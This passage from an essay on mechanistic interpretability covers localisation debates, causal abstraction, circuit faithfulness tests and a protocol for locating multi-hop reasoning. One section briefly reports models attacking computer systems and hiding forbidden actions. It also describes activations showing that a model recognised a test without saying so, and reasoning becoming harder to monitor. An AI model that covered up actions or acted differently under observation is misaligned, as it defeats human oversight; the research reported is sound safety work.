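Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from compression. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same thing. A summary that keeps only the main patterns also loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

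The argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less so against a short explanation of one behaviour, for which most of the weights may be irrelevant. It also creates a problem for the holistic alternative, because a theory of the whole model has even more to compress. The warning about unusual cases applies to any summary, whether it describes attention heads or patterns of activity. The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification, for example, reproduced the model's successes much better than its errors.

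Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localisation and decomposition. Philosophers must then either stretch the idea of a mechanism to include these explanations or accept them as counterexamples. *Machine-Likeness and Explanation by Decomposition* argues that decomposition succeeds only in systems with enough causal order. If so, the sceptics could be right about some behaviours of a network and wrong about others.

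### Multiple realisability

Self-repair has inspired a different objection. Philosophers call a function *multiply realisable* if different physical states or processes can carry it out. Pain is the usual example, since an octopus and a human may both feel it with very different nervous systems. According to the objection, if a network can produce the same behaviour through different components, an account that ties the behaviour to particular components describes only one way of producing it. Intervening on those components may also make the network switch to others, which would change the process the experiment was meant to measure.

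The backup name movers fit this description well. The statement "some head copies the name that the S-inhibition heads point to" remains true after researchers ablate the name movers, while "the name movers copy it" does not. The more abstract statement explains more because it predicts what happens after the ablation.

But researchers could state it only because they had identified both groups. Multiple realisability means that a function need not always belong to the same components, but it still allows researchers to say which components carry it out on a given input, or which ones would take over. A network with so many alternatives that nobody could list them or describe what they have in common would be a much more serious obstacle.

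### Lesions in a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still worked.

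Disabling a single transistor usually either made no difference or stopped all three games, but sometimes it stopped only one. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form units such as adders, which any program can use. The games send the chip different instructions, so losing one transistor may affect an operation that only one game relies on. It is therefore wrong to conclude, by the usual logic of such experiments, that the transistors whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong are where the chip handles that game.

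This is a hard case for localisation because the experiment worked as intended. The lesions were precise and their effects were real and repeatable, but finding that a part was necessary for only one game still revealed little about its function. Finding that an attention head matters only for arithmetic prompts could be misleading in the same way.

The chip is also a counterexample to the holistic argument. Running a game depends on interactions among many transistors, and lesioning them one at a time doesn't reveal how the chip works. But the correct explanation refers to parts, such as adders and registers, and their connections. The researchers had chosen parts that were too small. Larger parts may not explain a neural network, however, because nobody designed its hierarchy the way engineers designed the chip's.

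Researchers can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

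### Choosing better parts

If heads and neurons are the wrong parts, better ones might make a distributed behaviour look local. The features that Lindsey and colleagues used in place of neurons are one attempt. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights instead. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

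Each piece, or *subcomponent*, reads one direction, v_c, of the incoming activations and writes along one direction, u_c. Δ is what the pieces don't capture. Training keeps Δ small and favours sets of pieces in which only a few matter on any given input.

Under the strict definition of "matter", removing the unimportant pieces in any combination, fully or partly, must not change the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method searches for the ones that change the output most and trains against them. Suppose that removing pieces A and B together changes nothing, but removing either one alone does. Their effects cancel, so an ordinary test might classify both as unimportant. The strict definition counts both as important, which guards against the weakness of learned masks described earlier, that they can delete parts whose effects cancel.

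Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Some of the subcomponents in its attention layers span several heads, so a computation that looks distributed over heads can be compact when described in subcomponents. They also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons. These results are promising, but the model is very small, and they don't show that a long chain of reasoning will divide as neatly.

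If researchers are free to choose what counts as a component, someone could call the entire network one component and declare every behaviour localised. Braun and colleagues avoid this by requiring each component to be simple. Other requirements would give different components, and researchers have no agreed way to choose between them. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that where one circuit ends and another begins is the central confusion, although many treat it as a detail.

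### Neurons that are readable but not decisive

Recent work suggests that neurons may be better units for understanding a network than most researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one main job. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, this held in roughly 90% of cases, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job.

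In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model made up of many *experts*, groups of neurons of which only some are active for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the active experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could also be used to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text.

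None of this shows that a behaviour is localised. Each of the hundred neurons in the opening table could be fully described by "raises the logit of Rome" and still contribute only 1% of the effect. Conversely, one neuron could account for a behaviour by itself but respond to so many other things that nobody could describe it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a fact can be readable in individual neurons and still be distributed across many of them. They examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so its inputs seem unrelated but its contribution is the same. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Yet making the model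 get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact.

The number of neurons involved can be very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures cover everything the model needs for its predictions, so a single behaviour may need far fewer. The method keeps the most active neurons, which aren't necessarily the most useful, so a better selection might be smaller.

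When many neurons are involved in even a single fact, each may contribute a little, or a few may be enough while the rest act as backups. Ablating progressively larger random subsets would help distinguish these possibilities. If the contributions simply add up, the damage should rise roughly in proportion to the number of neurons removed, but with backups it should stay small until few working alternatives remain.

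## Causal theories of a whole computation

Ablating random sets of neurons can show how widely a behaviour is spread, but not how the parts produce it together. Explaining that requires a *holistic causal theory*, which describes the whole computation in terms of its variables instead of listing the components responsible. The theory has to specify the variables, how each depends on the others, and which activity in the network corresponds to each. It also has to correctly predict what happens when someone changes that activity.

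Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One theory is that it adds the first two and then the third:

P = a + b

output = P + c

Another theory is that the network adds b and c first. Both theories give the right answer to every sum, so the network's ordinary answers can't show which is correct. The theories differ only in the intermediate variable, and testing that requires an intervention.

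### Swapping a partial sum

In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the network on a base input but gives one variable the value it takes on a source input. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), where P is 9. Inserting this 9 into the base run should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The intervention is a form of activation patching, but the theory predicts the exact new output, not just that it will change.

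These two inputs are a poor choice for telling the theories apart. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A source of (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the swapped activity carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
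| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even an output of 13 would not prove that the network has already added a and b, because swapping activity that held the two numbers separately would also produce 13.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this kind of test into a general definition. An *alignment* gives each variable in the theory its own group of variables in the network, with no overlap between groups, and a rule for translating their activity into a value. The theory is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

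translation of (network after the intervention) = theory after the translated intervention

An alignment can ignore some of the network's variables, merge several into one, and treat different values as equivalent. Hundreds of neurons can therefore make up P, and many patterns of activity can count as P = 9.

The definition doesn't allow for partial matches, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the theory give the same output. Geiger and colleagues also show that ordinary patching fits the definition, because it tests a theory with one variable between input and output. Localisation and holistic theories therefore differ less than the debate about them suggests, mainly in that a holistic theory has more variables and more detail about how they are related.

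### A variable with no component of its own

A variable can have a definite causal role even if no neuron or head carries it alone. Suppose two neurons, n₁ and n₂, jointly store the partial sum P and an unrelated quantity q:

n₁ = P + q

n₂ = P − q

Later layers recover P by averaging n₁ and n₂. If q is 1 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 5 on the source input (4, 5, 6), the neurons are (4, 2) on the base and (14, 4) on the source. Replacing only n₁ with its source value makes the average 8, so the network outputs 11. Replacing only n₂ makes it output 7. Replacing both gives the predicted 12 but also changes q, which the network may use for something else. Setting the neurons to (10, 8) changes only P, because it changes their average and keeps their difference the same. In this case P is encoded along a direction in activation space, and each neuron holds a mixture of P and q.

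*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions by training. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a layer, a variable in the theory and a number of directions, k.
2. The program starts with k directions at right angles to one another, which form the rows of a matrix R.
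3. It runs the network on a base and a source input, and replaces the base activations along those directions only: new h = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).
4. It compares the network's output with the theory's prediction, such as 12, and adjusts R by gradient descent to bring them closer.
5. It repeats this for many pairs of inputs.

The network's weights never change. If the search succeeds, the researcher has found activity that, under intervention, behaves like the variable, even if that activity is spread over every neuron in the layer.

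Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (a, b and c) without mistakes, then searched each layer for several possible intermediate variables, using up to 256 directions. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and can use a when it processes b. But none of the partial sums fitted fully, so no single theory describes these layers.

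The theory that the activity carries the total, a + b + c, scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the numbers were still separate. With enough directions, a swap can transfer all three numbers at once. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the theory places too few constraints on the network.

### When any theory fits any network

Distributed alignment search considers only straight directions, which is a strong restriction on how a network may encode a variable. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a researcher may translate a layer's activations with any reversible function, however complicated, then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The theorem covers interventions that insert values produced by real inputs, and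 it has five conditions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They show that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly meet the second, if one ignores rounding. The third may fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

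The second and third conditions explain why the result is possible. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough function can extract a, b and c, compute any partial sum, and label part of its output P. After a swap, it can convert its output back into whatever activations make the network output 12. The function then does the reasoning that the theory attributes to the network.

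Experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items match in the same way, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons became much harder to find in the third layer, but non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly at every layer. The apparent location of these variables therefore depended on the type of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network, where random guessing would score 50%.

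They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification, using a theory with one intermediate variable that recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this theory perfectly to untrained models of every size, and to a large extent to small models that never learned the task. On the matching task, however, a theory in which the network copies the first item before computing the answer stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information seems to be present. The maps that the theorem guarantees may therefore be hard to find in practice.

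Restricting the map avoids the problem, at a cost:

| Restriction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Each variable must have its own neurons | Misses variables that share neurons, such as P and q above |
| The map must be linear | Misses non-linear encodings, for which there is growing evidence |
| The map must be simple | Nobody has a principled way to decide how simple |
| The map must work on inputs it wasn't trained on | The result depends on how unfamiliar those inputs are |

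Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, classifiers trained to read information from activations, and never settled how complex a probe should be. Requiring a map to work on new inputs is sensible because the theorem doesn't show that a map can be learned from limited data or will generalise. But Sutter and colleagues already measured accuracy on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind is evidently not enough.

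The linear restriction looks like the best of these options at present. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. An 8-layer non-linear map matched the theory almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps therefore provide evidence about what the model learned that the non-linear map mostly does not. But the restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, so a failure to find a variable might mean only that this assumption is wrong.

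Exhaustive searches of tiny networks have shown that several theories can fit even when the maps are restricted. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a problem of *identifiability*, the statistical question of whether the available evidence could single out one answer. If two theories make the same predictions for every permitted intervention, we can't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind.

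### Different theories for different inputs

A score of 70% on interchange interventions could mean that the theory is right about most inputs and wrong about the rest, or that it is a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues address this ambiguity by combining several theories and assigning each input to the one that fits it. For example, a combined theory could be that the network adds a and b first when a is small, but b and c first when a is larger.

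Researchers assign inputs that fit none of the candidate theories to a *trivial* theory, in which the network simply turns the input into the output. This theory is always correct but explains nothing. The *strength* of a combined theory is the share of inputs assigned to one of the candidates. Researchers can increase strength by accepting more failed swaps, or increase accuracy by leaving more inputs unexplained.

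To decide which inputs to assign to each theory, Pîslar and colleagues tested every theory on swaps between every pair of inputs. They then gave each theory the largest group of inputs they could find on which its average accuracy stayed above a threshold. On the addition task, combinations of theories covered more inputs than single theories at thresholds between 90% and 100%.

They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A model could evaluate this from the inside out, or first convert it to "X or not Y". There are only 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, single theories covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% of swaps to succeed, single theories covered all the inputs, so coverage figures are hard to interpret without the threshold.

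Some of the improvement is built into the analysis, since allowing several theories gives each input more chances to fit one. The same swaps were also used both to form the groups and to score them, and the groups don't have to follow a rule such as "a is small". A list of 56 inputs that fit a theory doesn't explain why the other eight don't, or predict whether a new input will. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network, or predicting each input's group in advance, would help show whether the model switches between methods.

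Each combined theory also describes only one layer (layer 7 for addition and layer 10 for logic). Nobody has yet joined these descriptions into an account of the whole computation, from input to answer.

### Stages in a logical deduction

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the whole network instead. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The model has to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning. The dataset covers 11 rules of logic and questions of one or two hops, and the researchers tested two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

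The first experiment replaced the activations for each part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, replacing the expression in middle layers, and replacing the final question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't simply reflect reading order. The question's effect in late layers is less informative, because the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt and information has to arrive there by the last layers.

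Patching individual tokens showed that information collects at the end of each part, for instance at the last token of the expression. In the middle layers, the effect moved from the stated truth values to the places where the expression mentions A and B, as if the model were looking up each variable. This lookup was clear in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and almost absent in Mistral, although Chen and colleagues call it universal. In late layers, the original facts still affected the answer, especially on harder problems, with an average correlation of 0.45 between a rule's difficulty and the size of this effect.

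They also sorted attention heads by what they attend to. *Splitting* heads mark the boundaries between parts, *transmission* heads carry information to the end of a part, and *fact-retrieval* heads attend back to truth values. The largest ablation of all three kinds together cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%, about chance, while ablating random heads did much less damage. The evidence for this division is weaker in the other model families. Mistral's accuracy also fell sharply when random heads were removed, and Llama's fell to the same level whichever kind was removed.

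The analysis covers only pairs of prompts where a model answered both the original and the altered version correctly:

| Model | Facts first | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1% | 40.0% |

Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so many of the pairs for Llama and Mistral may be correct by chance. These figures measure how much behaviour the researchers examined, not how much they explained. The study has no theory that predicts the output after a given swap, and it leaves what the MLPs do largely uncharacterised. It shows when the model uses the expression and where the information goes, but not how the model computes that "not A or not B" is true.

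The stages still appeared in the same order in all four models, although different heads carried them out, with different degrees of specialisation. This sequence is a useful outline for a causal theory, but it lacks the rules that connect the stages.

### Theories of training

Another kind of system-level theory concerns how networks learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes calling it *learning mechanics*. The theory would use a network's architecture, data and training procedure to predict aggregate quantities, such as the network's performance and broad properties of its weights and internal representations.

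They cite five lines of evidence:

- Mathematicians can fully solve the learning process in some simplified networks.
- Other networks become easier to analyse in a limit, for instance when their layers are infinitely wide.
- Simple empirical laws describe important quantities, as scaling laws do for performance.
- Researchers can separate out the effects of some training settings, such as the size of each update.
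- Different systems often develop similar behaviour and representations.

Researchers know all the equations of training and can record every weight and activation, but the complexity of the process still makes it hard to explain.

Learning mechanics would meet part of the standard for a causal theory, because it aims for quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. But its variables describe training and average behaviour. A law relating a model's size to its error does not show whether the model finds Texas before Austin, and Simon and colleagues do not claim that learning mechanics can show this. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other.

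One way to connect explanations of training with explanations of reasoning could be to study which internal structures training produces. For example, small transformers trained on invented facts needed a second copy of a fact before they could use it in the second hop of reasoning. A theory that predicted when such copies form would connect training to a specific reasoning step.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

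Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved away from this aim. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

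One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and safety teams now need to know what led to each incident. A third is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

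Translating activations into text has proved easier than explaining them completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not a true explanation, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

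An investigator who learns in this way that a model suspected it was being tested may not need to know which attention heads produced the suspicion. But predicting what the model would do if the suspicion were removed requires a causal claim and an intervention to check it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure progress. The fact that two leading teams made the same choice suggests that complete explanation takes more time and resources than the alternatives, but doesn't show that it is impossible. Most of Anthropic's reasons would apply even if the older programme were making steady progress.

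Cammarata is more optimistic and proposes studying networks' neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. If most neurons are readable, they could supply many of the variables for a causal theory. Researchers would still have to work out how those variables depend on one another and test the resulting theory on interventions they had not used to build it.

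## How to test whether a behaviour can be located

If a model answers a three-hop question correctly in a single forward pass, at least four internal arrangements could have produced the answer. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments whose results would differ depending on the arrangement.

### Four hypotheses

In a *located chain*, a small set of components carries out each hop and passes the result on. A *chain with backups* works the same way, except that other components can take over a hop when the usual ones fail. With *interchangeable circuits*, the model computes the same intermediate results every time, but many different subsets of its components can each produce them. In a *large-group effect*, only interventions on a large part of the network change the answer.

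| Test | Located chain | Chain with backups | Interchangeable circuits | Large-group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component | Large loss for each link | Little loss where a backup exists | Little loss for most components | Almost no loss |
| Ablate a set together | No worse than losing the most important link | A link and its backups cost far more together than separately | Sets that share few components do similar damage | Small sets do no more damage than random ones |
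| Insert a different bridge entity | Answer follows it | Answer follows it if the swap also covers the backups | Answer follows it in every circuit | Works only through many components at once |
| Extract the circuit repeatedly | Mostly the same components | Main components recur, backups come and go | Different components, same intermediate results | Very large circuits, or small ones that fail later tests |
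| Try new prompts | Same components still work | Main components and backups together still work | All circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts | No small circuit carries over |

No single row is enough to tell the four hypotheses apart. Inserting a bridge can work under all of them, since many components may write to one direction in the residual stream, and swapping that direction intervenes on all those components at once. Different hypotheses can also be true of different hops in the same question. If the model uses a shortcut, there may be no chain to locate.

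### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced *causal scrubbing*, one of the most demanding tests. Researchers start with a hypothesis about what information each component carries, then replace that component's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right.

For example, a researcher might think that a head carries only the country where an author was born. Ayn Rand, who wrote *Atlas Shrugged*, and Vladimir Nabokov, who wrote *Lolita*, were both born in Russia. The head's activation from a question about *Lolita* should then work equally well in the same question about *Atlas Shrugged*. If the model performs worse after this swap, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

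The full test treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test infeasible. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths across its 12 layers.

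Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because vague hypotheses are harder to refute. If a hypothesis allows every component to carry any information, it rules out every swap, so it passes automatically.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled networks, whose weights a program had generated from code, and four from trained transformers. Three of the tests were strict:

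- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to those of the full model.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

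| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming a variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two trained-network circuits that passed a test both came from toy transformers. The other two came from GPT-2 small.

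A pass on equivalence or independence is hard to interpret. Both tests treat the circuit as good unless there is enough evidence against it, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only which score is higher, so a circuit that was much too strong on half of the prompts and much too weak on the other half would pass.

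Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. With fewer than 29 random circuits, even beating all of them would not be enough to pass.

The published circuits did much better here. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits up to 90% of the size of the whole model, so their faithfulness was not due to chance. But Shi and colleagues could still remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for naming a later year, with little change in faithfulness.

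In their test of necessity, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone on both GPT-2 tasks. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, but not when they set them to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the similar result described earlier, for whole attention heads in the IOI circuit, in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs they tested. Removing more of a network therefore does not always do more harm, so random sets need to match the size of the set they are compared with.

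### What a faithfulness score depends on

Before measuring faithfulness, researchers have to make several choices, which Miller and colleagues list:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
- which values to put in their place;
- at which token positions to do so;
- whether to remove clean activations or restore them;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

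Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

In the original test, the 26-head IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested it using other reasonable methods, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score, and the version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from single prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

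The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

An average can also hide large errors. On some prompts, the IOI circuit's score reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

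Some of this variation arises because the experiments test different things. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is, while with mean ablation it only has to predict which name. Both methods are valid, but researchers should choose the one that fits their claim before they see the scores, and check whether the result holds with other reasonable choices.

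### Networks with a known answer

Even in compiled networks, where the code shows which components matter, the right circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Substituting values from another input leaves the information intact, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

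An earlier comparison counted one connection as part of the true circuit but searched with methods that substitute values from other inputs, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and had every method score connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Perfect recovery here is weak evidence about trained networks, because interactions were practically zero in 99 of the 129 compiled networks. The compiler, Tracr, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if such an operation also reads something else that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts. Even in the other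 30 networks, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

Most of these networks are therefore good examples of a located chain but not of the other three hypotheses. A better benchmark would include small networks built to match each hypothesis. One could contain a second copy of a hop that activates only when the first copy fails, and another could spread each hop over hundreds of components. A method would have to classify each benchmark network correctly before anyone relied on its results for a language model.

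### A protocol for a three-hop question

Consider the prompt "The capital of the country where the author of *Atlas Shrugged* was born is". The chain runs from the book to Ayn Rand, then to Russia, then to Moscow. This is a useful example because *Atlas Shrugged* is an American novel, so a direct association would probably give "Washington". The following changes help to separate the hops:

| Change to the prompt | Author | Country | Answer |
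|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ayn Rand | Russia | Moscow |
| *The Fountainhead* | Ayn Rand | Russia | Moscow |
| *Lolita* | Vladimir Nabokov | Russia | Moscow |
| *Don Quixote* | Miguel de Cervantes | Spain | Madrid |
| "official language" instead of "capital" | Ayn Rand | Russia | Russian |

Components that respond to *The Fountainhead* track the title. Those that respond to *Lolita* but not to *The Fountainhead* probably track the author, and those that respond only to *Don Quixote* probably track the country or the answer. The *Lolita* prompt has the same answer, so for that prompt researchers have to measure changes in later activations as well as in the output.

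A full test could then run as follows.

1. **Collect the questions.** Gather 600 questions with this structure, about books, films and other works. The model must answer each full question and each separate hop correctly, but fail when part of the question is missing. GPT-J managed only about a third of the multi-hop questions for which it knew every hop, so this may take 1,800 candidates or more. Use 200 questions for the search and keep 400 for testing, with no author or country in both groups. With 400 questions, the margin of error on a success rate is about 5 percentage points. Questions that share a country are not independent, so the true margin will be somewhat larger.

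2. **Fix the choices in advance.** Treat heads and MLPs as components and ablate them with values from prompts like the *Don Quixote* one. Use the logit difference between the two answers as the score, and repeat the main results with mean ablation. Set aside two templates that the search never uses, such as "Think of the country where the author of *Atlas Shrugged* was born. Its capital is".

3. **Check that there is a chain.** Take the activity for Spain from a question about the official language of the country where the author of *Don Quixote* was born, and insert it into the original run. The model should now answer "Madrid". Neither prompt has this answer on its own, so copying an answer from one run to the other can't explain it. Next, insert the activity for Cervantes from a question about the year he died. The answer should again be "Madrid", and Spain should replace Russia in the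 layers that follow. Inserting Nabokov should leave "Moscow" unchanged. If these swaps fail at every layer, there is no evidence of a chain to locate.

4. **Extract circuits.** Run the search 20 times with different random seeds and samples of questions. In half of the runs, penalise components that earlier circuits used. Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model, to see how much of the result comes from the search itself.

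5. **Ablate.** Remove each component alone, then the whole set for each hop, then that set together with its suspected backups. Compare every set with 100 random sets from outside the circuit that contain the same number of heads and MLPs in the same layers. Testing three hops on two templates makes six comparisons, so to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, each set should do more damage than 97 of the 100 random ones. Finally, remove random sets of increasing size, up to about half of the network.

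6. **Test on the held-out material.** Run the finished circuits on the 400 new questions and both new templates, without adjusting anything.

Some results would count clearly against each hypothesis. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but researchers should set them before the experiment.

| Hypothesis | Results that count against it |
|---|---|
| Located chain | Removing a hop's set leaves more than half of the score, or repeated searches share less than half of their components |
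| Chain with backups | Removing a hop's set together with the suspected backups costs no more than the sum of the separate losses |
| Interchangeable circuits | The circuits fail on different held-out prompts, or some of them ignore an inserted country |
| Large-group effect | A set of about 3% of the components is sufficient, does more damage than random sets and works on both new templates |

One comparison takes 100 × 400, or 40,000, forward passes, which is feasible for a model with a few billion parameters. Interpreting a negative result is harder. If 20 searches find no good small circuit, the behaviour might be a large-group effect, or the searches might have missed the circuit.

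### What can be proved

Testing every subset of components would show whether a behaviour can be located, but this is infeasible for a large network, and there may be no faster algorithm. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied networks made only of MLP layers, with single neurons as the components. They asked how hard it is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that matches the network's output on one input.

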